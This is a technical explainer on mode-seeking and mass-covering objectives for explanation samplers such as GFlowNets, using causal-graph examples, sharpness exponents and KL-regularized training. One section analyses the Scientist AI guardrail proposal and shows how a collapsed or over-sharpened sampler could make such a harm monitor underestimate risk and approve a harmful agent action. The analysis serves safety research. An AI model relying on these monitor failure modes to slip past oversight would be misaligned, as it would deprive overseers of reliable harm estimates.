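# Mode-seeking and mass-covering training objectives for samplers of explanations

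## What an explanation sampler is and how it can miss its target

An explanation sampler is a neural network trained to draw candidate explanations of some data at random, in proportion to their quality, so that an explanation twice as good as another comes up twice as often. Training minimizes a loss, or training objective, that measures how far the network's draws are from those proportions. Roughly, mode-seeking objectives penalize drawing bad explanations, while mass-covering objectives penalize missing good ones. No trained network gets the proportions exactly right, so the choice of objective largely determines which errors remain.

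### Causal graphs for a table of data

Suppose a clinic has a table with columns for its patients' sleep, stress and pain, and someone wants to know which of these causes which. A candidate explanation is a causal graph, with one node for each column and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The arrows can't form a loop, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph. There are 25 such graphs for three columns and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten.

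Say that poor sleep and pain go together in the table, but that the link vanishes among patients with the same level of stress. Three graphs account for this pattern:

- sleep → stress → pain
- pain → stress → sleep
- sleep ← stress → pain

The pattern rules out sleep → stress ← pain, because under that graph sleep and pain would be unrelated in the table as a whole. Statisticians call the three remaining graphs Markov equivalent because they imply the same independences between columns. Without further assumptions, data from more patients cannot distinguish them, however many are added. But the graphs have different implications for treatment, since relieving stress would ease pain under the first and third and do nothing for it under the second. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2025), a thesis on samplers of this kind, starts from the problem that someone who arbitrarily picks one of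 several equivalent graphs may make an unsafe decision based on it.

Each explanation x has a positive score R(x), which allows it to be compared with others. For causal graphs, the score is usually the graph's prior probability times its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the table given the graph, averaged over the possible strengths of its arrows. In other applications, the score is a learned estimate. The scores of all explanations add up to the normalizing constant Z, and dividing each score by Z gives the target distribution, R(x)/Z, whose probabilities sum to one. When the score is prior times marginal likelihood, the target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each graph given the data. As an invented example, if the three good graphs score 6 each and the other 22 score 2 in total, then Z is 20 and each good graph has a target probability of 0.30.

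Z takes a moment to compute for 25 graphs, but with ten columns, a computer that scored a million graphs a second would need about 130,000 years. One can still quickly tell which of two graphs is better, because Z cancels when one graph's probability is divided by the other's. However, those two scores alone do not show what share of the total either graph holds, or whether there is a far better graph that nobody has scored.

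### Building a graph edge by edge

The traditional way to sample from such a target is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from graph to graph by adding or removing one edge at a time. It can take a very long time to get from one high-scoring region to another. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds each object from scratch. Its training aims to make the probability of producing each object proportional to that object's score.

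Their sampler begins with a graph that has no edges. At each step, a neural network takes the current graph and outputs a probability of stopping and a probability of adding each possible edge. A mask rules out edges that are already present or would close a loop. These step probabilities make up the forward policy, P_F. A trajectory, τ, is the sequence of steps from the empty graph to the decision to stop, and its probability is the product of its step probabilities. If the network adds sleep → stress with probability 0.25, then stress → pain with probability 0.5, and then stops with probability 0.8, the trajectory has probability 0.10.

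Adding stress → pain first produces the same graph. A graph with k edges can be built in k! orders, and the probability that the sampler draws the graph is the sum of the probabilities of those orders. The graph above has two orders, while a graph with 20 edges has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Neither the target's probability nor the sampler's own can therefore be computed in practice, the first because of Z and the second because of the number of orders.

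A backward policy, P_B, gets round the second obstacle. It runs the construction in reverse and gives, for any graph, the probabilities of which step came last. Deleu and colleagues point out that one can simply fix it, for instance at an even choice among the edges. Each building order of a k-edge graph then receives a 1/k! share of that graph's target probability, so that every trajectory has a target of its own. The log-ratio error compares the two:

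δ(τ) = log [ P_F(τ) / ( R(x) P_B(τ | x) / Z ) ]

In the example, the trajectory's target is half of 0.30, or 0.15, and δ is log(0.10/0.15), about −0.41. A negative δ means the sampler takes this trajectory too rarely. If δ is zero for every trajectory, adding up the probabilities of all the orders in which a graph can be built shows that the sampler draws every graph with exactly its target probability. The formula still contains Z, which training methods either estimate as they go or cancel out. The 2022 sampler cancels it by comparing graphs that differ in a single edge.

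The sampler is amortized because all the heavy computation happens in training. Afterwards, drawing a new graph takes a few passes through the network, and successive graphs are independent of each other, unlike those from a Markov chain. Deleu describes a fuller sense of amortization, in which the network also takes the data as an input and so can handle new tables without retraining. The 2022 network takes only the graph as input, so it has to be retrained for each new table.

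On-policy training computes the loss on trajectories that the sampler currently draws. Off-policy training takes trajectories from another source, such as random edges, stored draws from earlier in training, or graphs that experts have suggested. If the sampler never draws a graph, on-policy training computes no loss on it and so has nothing to correct there.

### Dropping good explanations and drawing bad ones

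Two example samplers both fail on the clinic's data. Sampler A always draws the first graph, and sampler B draws all 25 graphs equally often. The table uses the invented scores from above and splits the lower-scoring graphs into two groups: six that link every pair of columns (0.3 each) and sixteen that miss the pattern in the data (0.2 in total).

| | Target | Sampler A | Sampler B |
|---|---|---|---|
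| sleep → stress → pain | 30% | 100% | 4% |
| pain → stress → sleep | 30% | 0% | 4% |
| sleep ← stress → pain | 30% | 0% | 4% |
| six graphs that link every pair | 9% | 0% | 24% |
| sixteen graphs that miss the pattern | 1% | 0% | 64% |
| **Resulting probability that relieving stress eases pain** | about 65% | 100% | 36% |

The failures of A and B are about equally bad for the question about treatment, but B's is much easier to notice. Every graph that A draws is as good as a graph can be here, so inspecting its output won't reveal that it leaves out 70% of the target. B leaves nothing out, but nearly two-thirds of its draws are poor, which anyone who checks the scores will notice quickly.

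A mode is an explanation, or a group of similar ones, that scores much higher than its surroundings. Each of the three good graphs is a mode, because adding or removing any one edge leads to a much worse graph. Sampler A shows mode collapse, which means it has put nearly all its probability on a few of the target's modes, in this case one. A mode-seeking objective penalizes the sampler for drawing low-scoring explanations but only slightly for dropping modes, so its typical failure looks like A. A mass-covering objective penalizes the sampler heavily for missing anything probable, even if avoiding this means making some improbable draws, so its failures tend to look more like B. The standard examples are the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Reverse KL, which averages over what the sampler draws, is mode-seeking,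 and forward KL, which averages over what the target would draw, is mass-covering.

The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe how a sampler behaves short of the optimum, when the network is too small to represent the target, training ends early, or some modes never turned up in training. This is the normal situation for a target with 10¹⁸ candidates. Both directions of the KL divergence reach zero only when sampler and target coincide, a property that Deleu notes for a whole family of divergences. A sampler that could reach the exact minimum would therefore match the target under either direction, so collapse is not the optimum of a mode-seeking objective.

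### Why sample in proportion instead of maximizing

Someone who needs only one good graph does not need an explanation sampler. Standard reinforcement learning trains a network to build the highest-scoring object it can find, and it would do that well on the clinic's table. The network could end up building only one of the three good graphs, and it could be any of them, because always building the same one gives the same reward as alternating between them.

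Proportional sampling is useful when someone uses the explanations to predict or decide. They can work out a prediction under each sampled graph and take the average, in which better-supported graphs weigh more because they come up more often. In the target column, this average is 65% for the question about stress and pain, which fairly summarizes the evidence in the table. A maximizer would answer 100% or 0%, depending on which graph it found. Deleu and colleagues cite earlier work in which single-graph methods gave poorly calibrated predictions, and they expect the problem to be worst when data are scarce. Proportional sampling also helps when the score is a learned estimate, because maximizing then tends to select whichever explanation has the most overestimated score.

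Deleu reports some of the reasonable objections to averaging over a posterior. Averaging assumes that one of the candidates is true. If one is, the posterior will typically concentrate on it as data accumulate, and the average becomes the prediction of a single model anyway. In practice, such averages also tend to predict worse than ordinary ensembles of models, perhaps because the truth is usually not among the candidates. The objection about accumulating data is much weaker for causal graphs, because data from more patients would only concentrate the posterior on the three equivalent graphs, which disagree about treatment. The objection that the candidates are all wrong seems harder to answer, but it concerns the target, so a better training objective would not fix it.

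### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ambitious plan for using explanation samplers in AI safety. The plan is to build a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the action goes ahead only if that probability is low enough.

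The 2025 design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that explain the data, and should sample each one with its Bayesian posterior probability. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down, so a longer theory must fit the data better to be as probable as a shorter one. The inference machine is a neural network that answers questions by approximating the average over all theories. It can learn this from data simulated with the theories that the world model samples. For training, Bengio and colleagues suggest GFlowNet objectives and related methods, and cite the causal-graph sampler as evidence that the idea can work. They concede that these methods have so far handled only theories that come from narrow domains and are short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

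Their safety argument depends on rival explanations keeping some probability. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well, and an action is harmful under one and harmless under the other. Averaging over both gives a probability of harm of one half, and the guardrail blocks the action. But a network that puts all its probability on the harmless explanation can score just as well under ordinary training objectives as one that keeps both. The Bayesian objective, by contrast, "pushes the learned hypothesis generator to cover all the plausible hypotheses".

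That claim correctly describes the objective's optimum, but we can only hope that training will reach it, as the paper acknowledges a few pages later. It compares the network to someone who has to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. That person's map will lack any mountain they haven't stood on or inferred from the surrounding terrain. The paper's partial remedy is to give the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed. This ensures that the system doesn't overlook those theories, but it doesn't help with theories nobody has thought of.

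LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit developing the Scientist AI, has since published two further accounts of the design. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and a neutral estimator that assigns probabilities to them. In this design, an occasional misleading argument from the generator is acceptable if the estimator judges it impartially. If past observations support two theories equally, the system should average over both without choosing between them. The overview does not specify a training loss for the generator.

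*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) goes into more detail and calls the two parts the Predictor and the Explainer. The Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns an estimate of the posterior probability that the statement is true. It can do this in one step, or the Explainer, "a learned amortized proposal model", can first sample a few unobserved statements that bear on the question, much as a proof sketch bears on a conjecture. The Predictor then supplies truth values for those statements, and the system averages its answers over several such sets.

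The design as of July 2026 still samples explanations and aims at a posterior, but the weights in the average are now the Predictor's probabilities. In the 2025 version, they were the frequencies with which the world model drew its theories. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation that does not itself determine what is true. In principle, this makes a collapsed Explainer harmless, because if the Predictor's probabilities were exact, the rules of probability would give the same average whichever statements the Explainer proposed.

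They will not be exact, which is why the design includes an Explainer. During training, the Predictor also learns about unobserved facts from the statements the Explainer proposes, so an Explainer that kept returning to one account would give the Predictor little practice on the others. To limit omissions, the Explainer has to include a statement about whether X is true whenever the data record that somebody claimed X, but no such rule covers explanations that nobody has put forward.

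The July paper lists requirements for training the Predictor but commits to no particular loss for either the Predictor or the Explainer. The Predictor's objective must never be negative and must reach zero only at the posterior. It must be a weighted average of losses on single queries, with a real share of the weight on queries about harm. The training must not favour a Predictor because of its answers' effects on the world. A footnote mentions the 2022 causal-graph sampler as an early implementation. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, describes the Explainer in one sentence and leaves the rest to later posts. The requirements don't specify forward or reverse KL, so the training could be either mass-covering or mode-seeking.

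A sampler that has collapsed on the best-scored explanation acts as a maximizer. If the guardrail relies on such a sampler in the case of the two equally good explanations, it will get the same one every time. If training happened to settle on the harmless explanation, the guardrail will estimate the probability of harm as zero instead of one half and allow the action. Inspecting the draws would not reveal the problem, because each one would be an excellent explanation of the data.

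## Setting the target distribution and its sharpness

A sampler that matches its target perfectly can still act as a maximizer if the target puts nearly all its probability on one explanation. Many people who train these samplers deliberately create such targets by raising every score to a power before training starts. The log-ratio error δ then measures the sampler against the altered target, so it can be zero on every trajectory even though the other explanations have almost no probability.

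### The sharpness exponent

That power is the sharpness exponent, β. The sharpened target gives explanation x the probability

p_β(x) = R(x)^β / Σ R(x′)^β

where the sum runs over all explanations x′. At β = 1 this is the ordinary target. An explanation that scores twice as high as another is twice as probable at β = 1, 16 times as probable at β = 4 and about 65,000 times as probable at β = 16. Suppose three explanations have posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

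| β | First explanation | Second explanation | Third explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 16 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.00004% |

*SkillFlow* (2026), which trains AI agents towards a target of this form, states that the distribution becomes uniform as β goes to zero and puts all its probability on the single best candidate as β goes to infinity. In this example, β = 16 is already close to the second limit. A sampler that matched the last row exactly would draw the second explanation about once in 3,500 tries and the third about once in 2.3 million.

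Suppose that some action does harm only under the second explanation. Averaged over the draws, the probability of harm is 30% at β = 1, 11% at β = 4 and 0.03% at β = 16. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose might well block the action at β = 1 and would almost certainly allow it at β = 16, even though nothing went wrong in training.

When the score is prior times likelihood, there is a simple way to see what sharpening does to the evidence. If an explanation fixes the probability of every row in the clinic's table, its likelihood is a product over rows, and raising that product to the fourth power has the same effect as entering every patient four times. The sampler then reports the confidence of a study four times as large. (The exponent also acts on the prior, which exaggerates any initial preference between explanations.)

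Sharpening does not separate explanations whose scores are exactly equal. The clinic's three equivalent graphs would each keep a third of their combined probability at any β, and only the 22 worse graphs would disappear as β rises. But sharpening magnifies even small differences in score. If a slightly uneven prior gave one of the three graphs a score 10% higher than the others, its share among them would be 35% at β = 1 and 70% at β = 16.

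### When one score is wrong

Sharpening also magnifies mistakes in the score, which matters most when the score is a learned estimate. Suppose 100 explanations are equally good, but the scoring model scores one of them ten times too high. That explanation should get 1% of the draws. At β = 1 it gets 10/109 of them, or about 9%. At β = 4 it gets 10,000/10,099, or about 99%, and a maximizer would return it every time.

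Proportional sampling therefore limits the damage from an isolated error, since 91% of the draws still come from the other 99 explanations. But the overrated explanation is still drawn ten times as often as any other, in proportion to its score, and more training would only reproduce this error more precisely. The protection weakens quickly as errors become more common. If the model overrated 20 of the 100 explanations tenfold, those 20 would make up 71% of the draws even at β = 1.

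### Why practitioners sharpen

The usual reason for sharpening the target is that good candidates are rare. If one candidate scores 100 and a million others score 1 each, a faithful sampler at β = 1 draws the good one about once in 10,000 samples. At β = 4 it draws it 99% of the time. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) trained a sampler to schedule the operations of a computer program. With the score set equal to the speedup, finding fast schedules took a prohibitive number of samples, so the paper added a temperature to the score. A lower temperature, like a higher β, makes the target sharper. Setting the temperature too high gave poor schedules, while setting it too low gave little diversity or unstable training.

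Large exponents are common in molecule design, where the score is usually a predicted binding strength. *Scalable and Cost-Efficient de Novo Template-Based Molecular Generation* (2025) ran several existing generators with exponents between 8 and 64, depending on the generator and the protein. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) used an exponent of 1 for one molecule task and 16 for another. The effect of an exponent depends on the range of the scores. A molecule that scores 0.9 is 2.6 times as probable as one that scores 0.8 when the exponent β is 8, and 285 times as probable when β is 48.

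A large exponent is fine if the aim is a list of promising molecules. A speedup or a binding score is not a probability, so there is no special reason to use β = 1, and the designer can choose whatever exponent gives the most useful list. When the target is a posterior, β = 1 is the only exponent at which an explanation's frequency among the draws equals its probability given the data. Using an exponent of 16 or 48, as in molecule design, would therefore badly distort any average taken over the draws.

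The measured effect of β on diversity depends on how diversity is measured. *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026) varied β on three tasks in which a sampler builds RNA strings of 14 bases, and counted the distinct high-scoring modes the sampler found. β = 20 did best on the first two tasks, and β = 1 did clearly worst on the first. On the third and hardest task, β = 10 did best overall, while β = 20 gave a higher average score but was unstable. According to the paper, too large an exponent turns middling scores into low ones, so the sampler neglects regions with those scores and risks mode collapse.

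So a sharper target can lead the sampler to discover more modes, at least up to a point, because it spends fewer draws on poor strings and has more left for good ones. But the number of modes found does not measure whether the sampler would give rival explanations their proper weight, since a mode is counted once it has appeared, however small its share of the draws. The experiment also used the paper's own training method, which restricts the sampler to a changing subset of building blocks, and the best exponents may differ for other methods.

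Sharpening has limits even when only high scores matter. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested whether β values from 512 to 8,192 could outweigh an exponentially large number of poor candidates. The GFlowNets still performed decently, which surprised the researchers, but they did not match the best setting of the paper's alternative method at any of these values. At β = 8,192, the loss on one task reached the millions, because β multiplies every difference in log score and trajectory balance squares the resulting error.

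In principle, weighting each draw by R(x)^(1−β) undoes the sharpening. This would work tolerably well for the three explanations above at β = 4, where the third still gets 2% of the draws. At β = 16, it would take millions of draws for the third to appear, and it can't be reweighted until it does.

### Training one network for several values of β

A temperature-conditional sampler is trained on a range of exponents β. The network receives β as an extra input, and each training step picks a value of β, raises the score to that power and computes the loss against the resulting target. After training, the user can set β = 1 to average over explanations, or a higher value to get a shortlist. One generator in the 2025 molecule comparison works this way, with β drawn uniformly between 16 and 64 for one of the proteins. That range excludes β = 1, so the training covers only sharp targets.

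The scheduling paper conditioned both the forward and the backward policy on temperature, partly because different programs had different ideal temperatures. It also proved a continuity theorem, which shows that the flows (the amounts of probability passing through each building step) change gradually when the scores do. This suggests why a single network can handle different temperatures. It has to learn a smooth family of policies, so what it learns at one temperature should help at nearby ones.

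*Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* (2023) found that how well a sampler responds to β depends on how β enters the network. One design fed β through the network's layers and could not shift its draws effectively as β changed. The paper's own design converts β into a single number that scales the network's outputs just before they become step probabilities, and its draws moved towards high scores as β rose. After training on a fixed dataset at fairly low values of β, it could produce candidates better than any in the dataset when run at higher values. It also beat separate networks each trained at a single β. These results are good evidence that the sampler can extrapolate towards higher scores, but weaker evidence that it samples in the right proportions at values of β it never trained on.

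Annealing instead changes β during training. Training starts with a small β, so the target is nearly flat and the sampler visits many regions, and then raises β in stages. This can help the sampler find modes it would have missed under a sharp target. The final target is still the one set by the final β, though. If that β is 16, a sampler that found every mode early on should still drop nearly all of them by the end.

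### Reward maximization with a KL penalty

A target can also be sharp without anyone having chosen an exponent. A common form of reinforcement learning, especially for language models, maximizes a reward r(x) while penalizing the network for moving away from the distribution it started with. That starting distribution plays the part of a prior. If q is the sampler and λ is the KL weight, the quantity to maximize is

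J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − λ · KL(q ‖ prior)

where E_q is an average over the sampler's draws. Most papers write the KL weight as β, which is unfortunate, because a large KL weight makes the target flatter.

This looks like maximization with a brake, but it is a sampling problem. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Both terms of J are averages over the sampler's draws, so they combine into one:

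J(q) = −λ · E_q[ log q(x) − log( prior(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) ) ]

Dividing prior(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) by its sum over all x, Z_λ, gives a proper probability distribution, p_λ. The objective then becomes

J(q) = λ log Z_λ − λ · KL(q ‖ p_λ)

The first term does not depend on the sampler, so maximizing J is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to p_λ, and the best sampler is p_λ itself. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same target with a Lagrange multiplier.

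Suppose the reward is the log-likelihood of the data. With a KL weight of 1, the target is the prior times the likelihood, which is the posterior. With a KL weight of 0.25, it is the prior times the likelihood to the fourth power. A KL weight of λ therefore has the same effect as setting β to 1/λ, except that it raises only the likelihood to that power, not the prior. If the prior is uniform, the two are identical.

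GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out how sharp these targets are at common settings. For any two outputs,

log [ p_λ(x₁) / p_λ(x₂) ] = log [ prior(x₁) / prior(x₂) ] + ( r(x₁) − r(x₂) ) / λ

If two outputs have equal prior probabilities and the KL weight is 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one output more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. They conclude that much of the collapse seen in language-model training comes from solving the stated problem correctly. An entropy bonus, which rewards the sampler for spreading out without reference to a prior, has the same difficulty because its target is proportional to exp(r(x)/weight).

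The formula also gives the KL weight at which the most probable output changes. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one mode had a reward of 0.75 and was fairly probable under the prior, while another had a reward of 1 and was less probable. The formula gives the two modes equal probability at a KL weight of about 0.13. The trained policies did switch from favoring the first mode to favoring the second between weights of 0.15 and 0.10. The KL weight therefore sets how much extra reward an output needs to overcome a given disadvantage in the prior.

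Very sharp targets also cause numerical problems. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, note that with rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL weight of 0.005, the unnormalized probabilities can reach e²⁰⁰. Capping them at e²⁰ would remove the differences between outputs with rewards above 0.1. They instead multiply the log-ratio error by the KL weight before applying the loss. This keeps the numbers manageable, and the error is still zero at the same solution, so the target stays as sharp as before.

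A larger KL weight preserves only the diversity already in the starting distribution, and it can greatly reduce accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested KL weights from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model. At 0.3, the model scored 0.93 for diversity on a task called PantryPlan, about the same as before training (0.91), and its success rate within eight attempts was 83%. On a second task, MathIR, the same KL weight gave a success rate of only 21%, compared with 82% for a method that rehearses solutions found earlier in training. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) supports this with a theoretical analysis, in which the penalty helps when the starting model is already capable and hinders learning when it is weak.

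The rule that a small KL weight means maximization has an exception when several outputs share the highest reward. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators, shows that the target shrinks to a single output as the KL weight goes to zero if only one output has the highest reward. With a reward of 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, there are usually many best outputs. Dymetman proves that the target then approaches the prior restricted to correct answers. No correct answer disappears, and they all keep their relative probabilities, so an answer that was a tenth as probable as another before training is still a tenth as probable afterwards.

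This holds only for a network that can represent the target. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct, for which the ideal probabilities are 20%, 44% and 36%. One sampler nearly matches these proportions but gives a wrong answer 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single correct answer. With a KL weight below about 0.06, the second sampler has the higher J. If a network can't get both the proportions and the accuracy right, lowering the KL weight pushes it towards a few correct answers, even though the target includes all of them.

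## Choosing the direction of the KL divergence

Dymetman proved that maximizing a reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to a target distribution. Minimizing the forward KL to the same target would give the same optimum, but the two divergences rank imperfect samplers very differently, and the forward KL is usually harder to compute.

### Two averages of the log-ratio error

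Let p(τ) = R(x) P_B(τ | x) / Z be the target's probability for trajectory τ, so that the log-ratio error δ(τ) is the log of P_F(τ)/p(τ). The two divergences average this error over different draws:

reverse KL = KL(P_F ‖ p) = E_{τ∼P_F}[ δ(τ) ]

forward KL = KL(p ‖ P_F) = E_{τ∼p}[ −δ(τ) ]

Reverse KL weights the error on each trajectory by how often the sampler takes it, so a trajectory that the sampler never takes adds nothing. Forward KL instead uses the target's probability for that trajectory as the weight, and is infinite if the sampler never takes a trajectory that has nonzero probability under the target.

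Users care about finished explanations, and both formulas are about trajectories. The link comes from splitting a trajectory's probability into the probability of its explanation x and the probability of the building order given x:

KL(P_F(τ) ‖ p(τ)) = KL(P_F(x) ‖ p(x)) + E_{x∼P_F}[ KL(P_F(τ | x) ‖ P_B(τ | x)) ]

The last term cannot be negative, so the divergence over trajectories is at least as large as the divergence over finished explanations. The same split works for forward KL, with the average taken over the target. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) uses this bound to justify training on trajectories, because pushing the larger divergence to zero forces the smaller one to zero.

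When the bound is above zero, it can be loose. Suppose a sampler draws the graph sleep → stress → pain exactly as often as it should, but always adds the same edge first, while the backward policy splits the two orders evenly. For this graph, the extra term is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), under reverse KL and infinite under forward KL. Training then tries to correct the order of the edges, which doesn't matter, unless the backward policy also learns and adapts to the sampler's order.

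### An example with two yes/no parts

Suppose an explanation has two yes/no parts. The target gives probability 0.49 to "both yes", 0.49 to "both no" and 0.01 to each mixed case. The sampler has to choose the two parts independently, saying yes to the first with probability a and to the second with probability b. It cannot match the target, so the two divergences have to settle for different compromises:

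| | Target | Lowest forward KL | Lowest reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 49% | 25% | 95.3% |
| Both no | 49% | 25% | 0.06% |
| Only the first yes | 1% | 25% | 2.3% |
| Only the second yes | 1% | 25% | 2.3% |
| **Forward KL (nats)** | 0 | 0.60 | 2.96 |
| **Reverse KL (nats)** | 0 | 1.27 | 0.67 |

Under the target, each part is "yes" with probability 0.5, so the only terms in the forward KL that depend on the sampler are −½ log a − ½ log(1 − a) and the same expression in b. Their sum is smallest at a = b = 0.5. The sampler then gives each of the four cases a probability of 25%, so half of its draws are mixed cases, which have almost no probability under the target.

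For reverse KL, setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

log( a / (1 − a) ) = (2b − 1) · log 49

and the same equation holds with a and b swapped. The even spread solves both equations, but it is a balance point like a pencil on its tip. If b rises slightly above one half, a higher a lowers the divergence, which in turn favors a higher b. The process stops at a = b ≈ 0.976, where the sampler draws "both yes" 95% of the time and "both no" about once in 1,700 draws. An equally good solution keeps "both no" instead, and the starting weights and the luck of the early draws decide which mode survives.

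If the second choice can depend on the first, the sampler can reproduce the target exactly. It chooses yes for the first part half the time and then repeats that choice for the second part with probability 0.98, which makes both divergences zero. The direction of the KL divergence therefore matters when the sampler can't represent the target or hasn't finished learning it.

The problem of independent parts has come up in causal discovery. In *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022) used forward KL to train AVICI, a network that takes a table of data and outputs a probability for every possible arrow, with each arrow independent of the others. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery*, Dhir, Ashman and colleagues (2024) tested it on tables with two correlated columns, X and Y, built so that the data could not reveal the direction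 of cause. A correct sampler would draw X → Y half the time and Y → X half the time. AVICI drew one of these two graphs in 49% of cases, no arrow in 32%, and both arrows, which form a loop, in 19%. The two arrows appeared in about 45% and 42% of the draws, so independent choices would produce both in 0.45 × 0.42, or about 19%, of draws, which matches the observed rate of loops.

Two other networks in that test could make one arrow depend on another. CSIvA, which samples the arrows one at a time, produced the two correct graphs 49% and 51% of the time. The paper's own network, BCNP, which first samples an ordering of the columns and then only arrows consistent with it, produced them 50% and 49% of the time.

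A sampler that can represent the target can still approximate it poorly. On graphs with 20 columns and about 60 arrows, CSIvA ranked possible arrows no better than chance, which Dhir and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of generating so many entries in sequence. A GFlowNet also chooses each arrow based on the earlier ones, so its errors are more likely to come from incomplete learning than from being forced to treat arrows as independent.

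### Following reverse KL downhill

Training changes the network's weights by following the gradient of the loss. For reverse KL with a fixed backward policy, the product rule gives

∇KL(P_F ‖ p) = Σ_τ δ(τ) ∇P_F(τ) + Σ_τ P_F(τ) ∇δ(τ)

The target does not depend on the weights, so ∇δ(τ) equals ∇log P_F(τ), which is ∇P_F(τ)/P_F(τ). The second sum is therefore Σ ∇P_F(τ), the gradient of a total that always equals one, and it vanishes. Writing ∇P_F as P_F ∇log P_F in the first sum leaves

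∇KL(P_F ‖ p) = E_{τ∼P_F}[ δ(τ) ∇log P_F(τ) ]

This is the score-function estimator, called REINFORCE in reinforcement learning. (The "score function" here is the gradient of the log-probability and is unrelated to the score R.) In practice, the sampler draws a batch of trajectories, and training computes δ for each. The update then makes trajectories with positive δ less probable and those with negative δ more probable.

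The unknown log Z only adds a constant to δ, which doesn't change the expected gradient because ∇log P_F averages to zero over the sampler's own draws. Minimizing the reverse KL therefore requires only those draws and their scores.

Adding a constant can also reduce noise. Every graph in a batch might have a log score around −5,000, because a large table is improbable under any explanation. Without a correction, every draw would push the weights hard in the same direction, obscuring the useful differences between draws. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the batch average. Zimmermann, Lindsten and colleagues (2022), in *A Variational Perspective on Generative Flow Networks*, note that the estimate stays unbiased if each trajectory's baseline is the average over only the other trajectories. With such corrections, reverse-KL training converged far faster on a set-building task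 in da Silva, de Souza da Silva and Mesquita (2024), *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets*.

A baseline can't bring back a mode that the sampler no longer draws. For example, a sampler that can represent the two-part target might still reach the distribution in the table's collapsed column partway through training. The error for "both no" would then be δ ≈ −6.7, which would produce a strong correction, but only about one in 28 batches of 64 draws would contain "both no". The other batches would contain no direct evidence that the second mode exists.

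### Importance weights for forward KL

The gradient of forward KL looks simpler, because the distribution that it averages over does not change with the network's weights:

∇KL(p ‖ P_F) = −E_{τ∼p}[ ∇log P_F(τ) ]

Training draws a trajectory from the target and raises the sampler's probability of producing it. In the two-part example, "both no" would make up nearly half of the training draws, however rarely the sampler produced it. But this method requires draws from the target, which is what the sampler is meant to learn to produce.

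Importance weighting gets around this by reweighting draws from elsewhere. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_F(τ) gives

∇KL(p ‖ P_F) = −E_{τ∼P_F}[ w(τ) ∇log P_F(τ) ],  with w(τ) = p(τ) / P_F(τ) = e^{−δ(τ)}

The target's probability should be in the numerator of w, so that a trajectory the sampler takes too rarely gets more weight when it does appear. If the ratio were inverted, training would reinforce trajectories that the sampler already takes too often. If the trajectories come from another source, that source's probability replaces P_F(τ) in the denominator.

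The formula is exact on average but can be very inaccurate in any one batch. For the collapsed sampler, a "both yes" draw has a weight of 0.51, a mixed draw 0.43 and a "both no" draw about 850. Since Z is unknown, one usually computes the weights without it and divides them by their total over the batch. In the rare batch of 64 that contains a single "both no", that draw gets more than 95% of the weight, and the other 63 barely affect the update.

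The more common batches, which contain no "both no" samples, cause a subtler problem. After reweighting, such a batch approximates a target without that mode, in which "both yes" has a probability of 96.1%. The sampler currently gives "both yes" a probability of 95.3%, so the update raises it and worsens the collapse. This happens because dividing by the batch total biases the estimate toward what the sampler already does.

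In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference*, McNamara, Loper and Regier (2024) describe this as a "circular pathology" of reweighted wake-sleep, an established importance-weighted method, and report that it leads to highly concentrated samplers. A loss intended to be mass-covering can therefore produce mode collapse when it can only be estimated from the sampler's own draws. Their alternative uses sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of candidates from the prior towards the posterior by gradually introducing the likelihood. The bias in its gradient estimates vanishes as the number of iterations grows, and it fitted posteriors more accurately than existing methods on simulated and real data.

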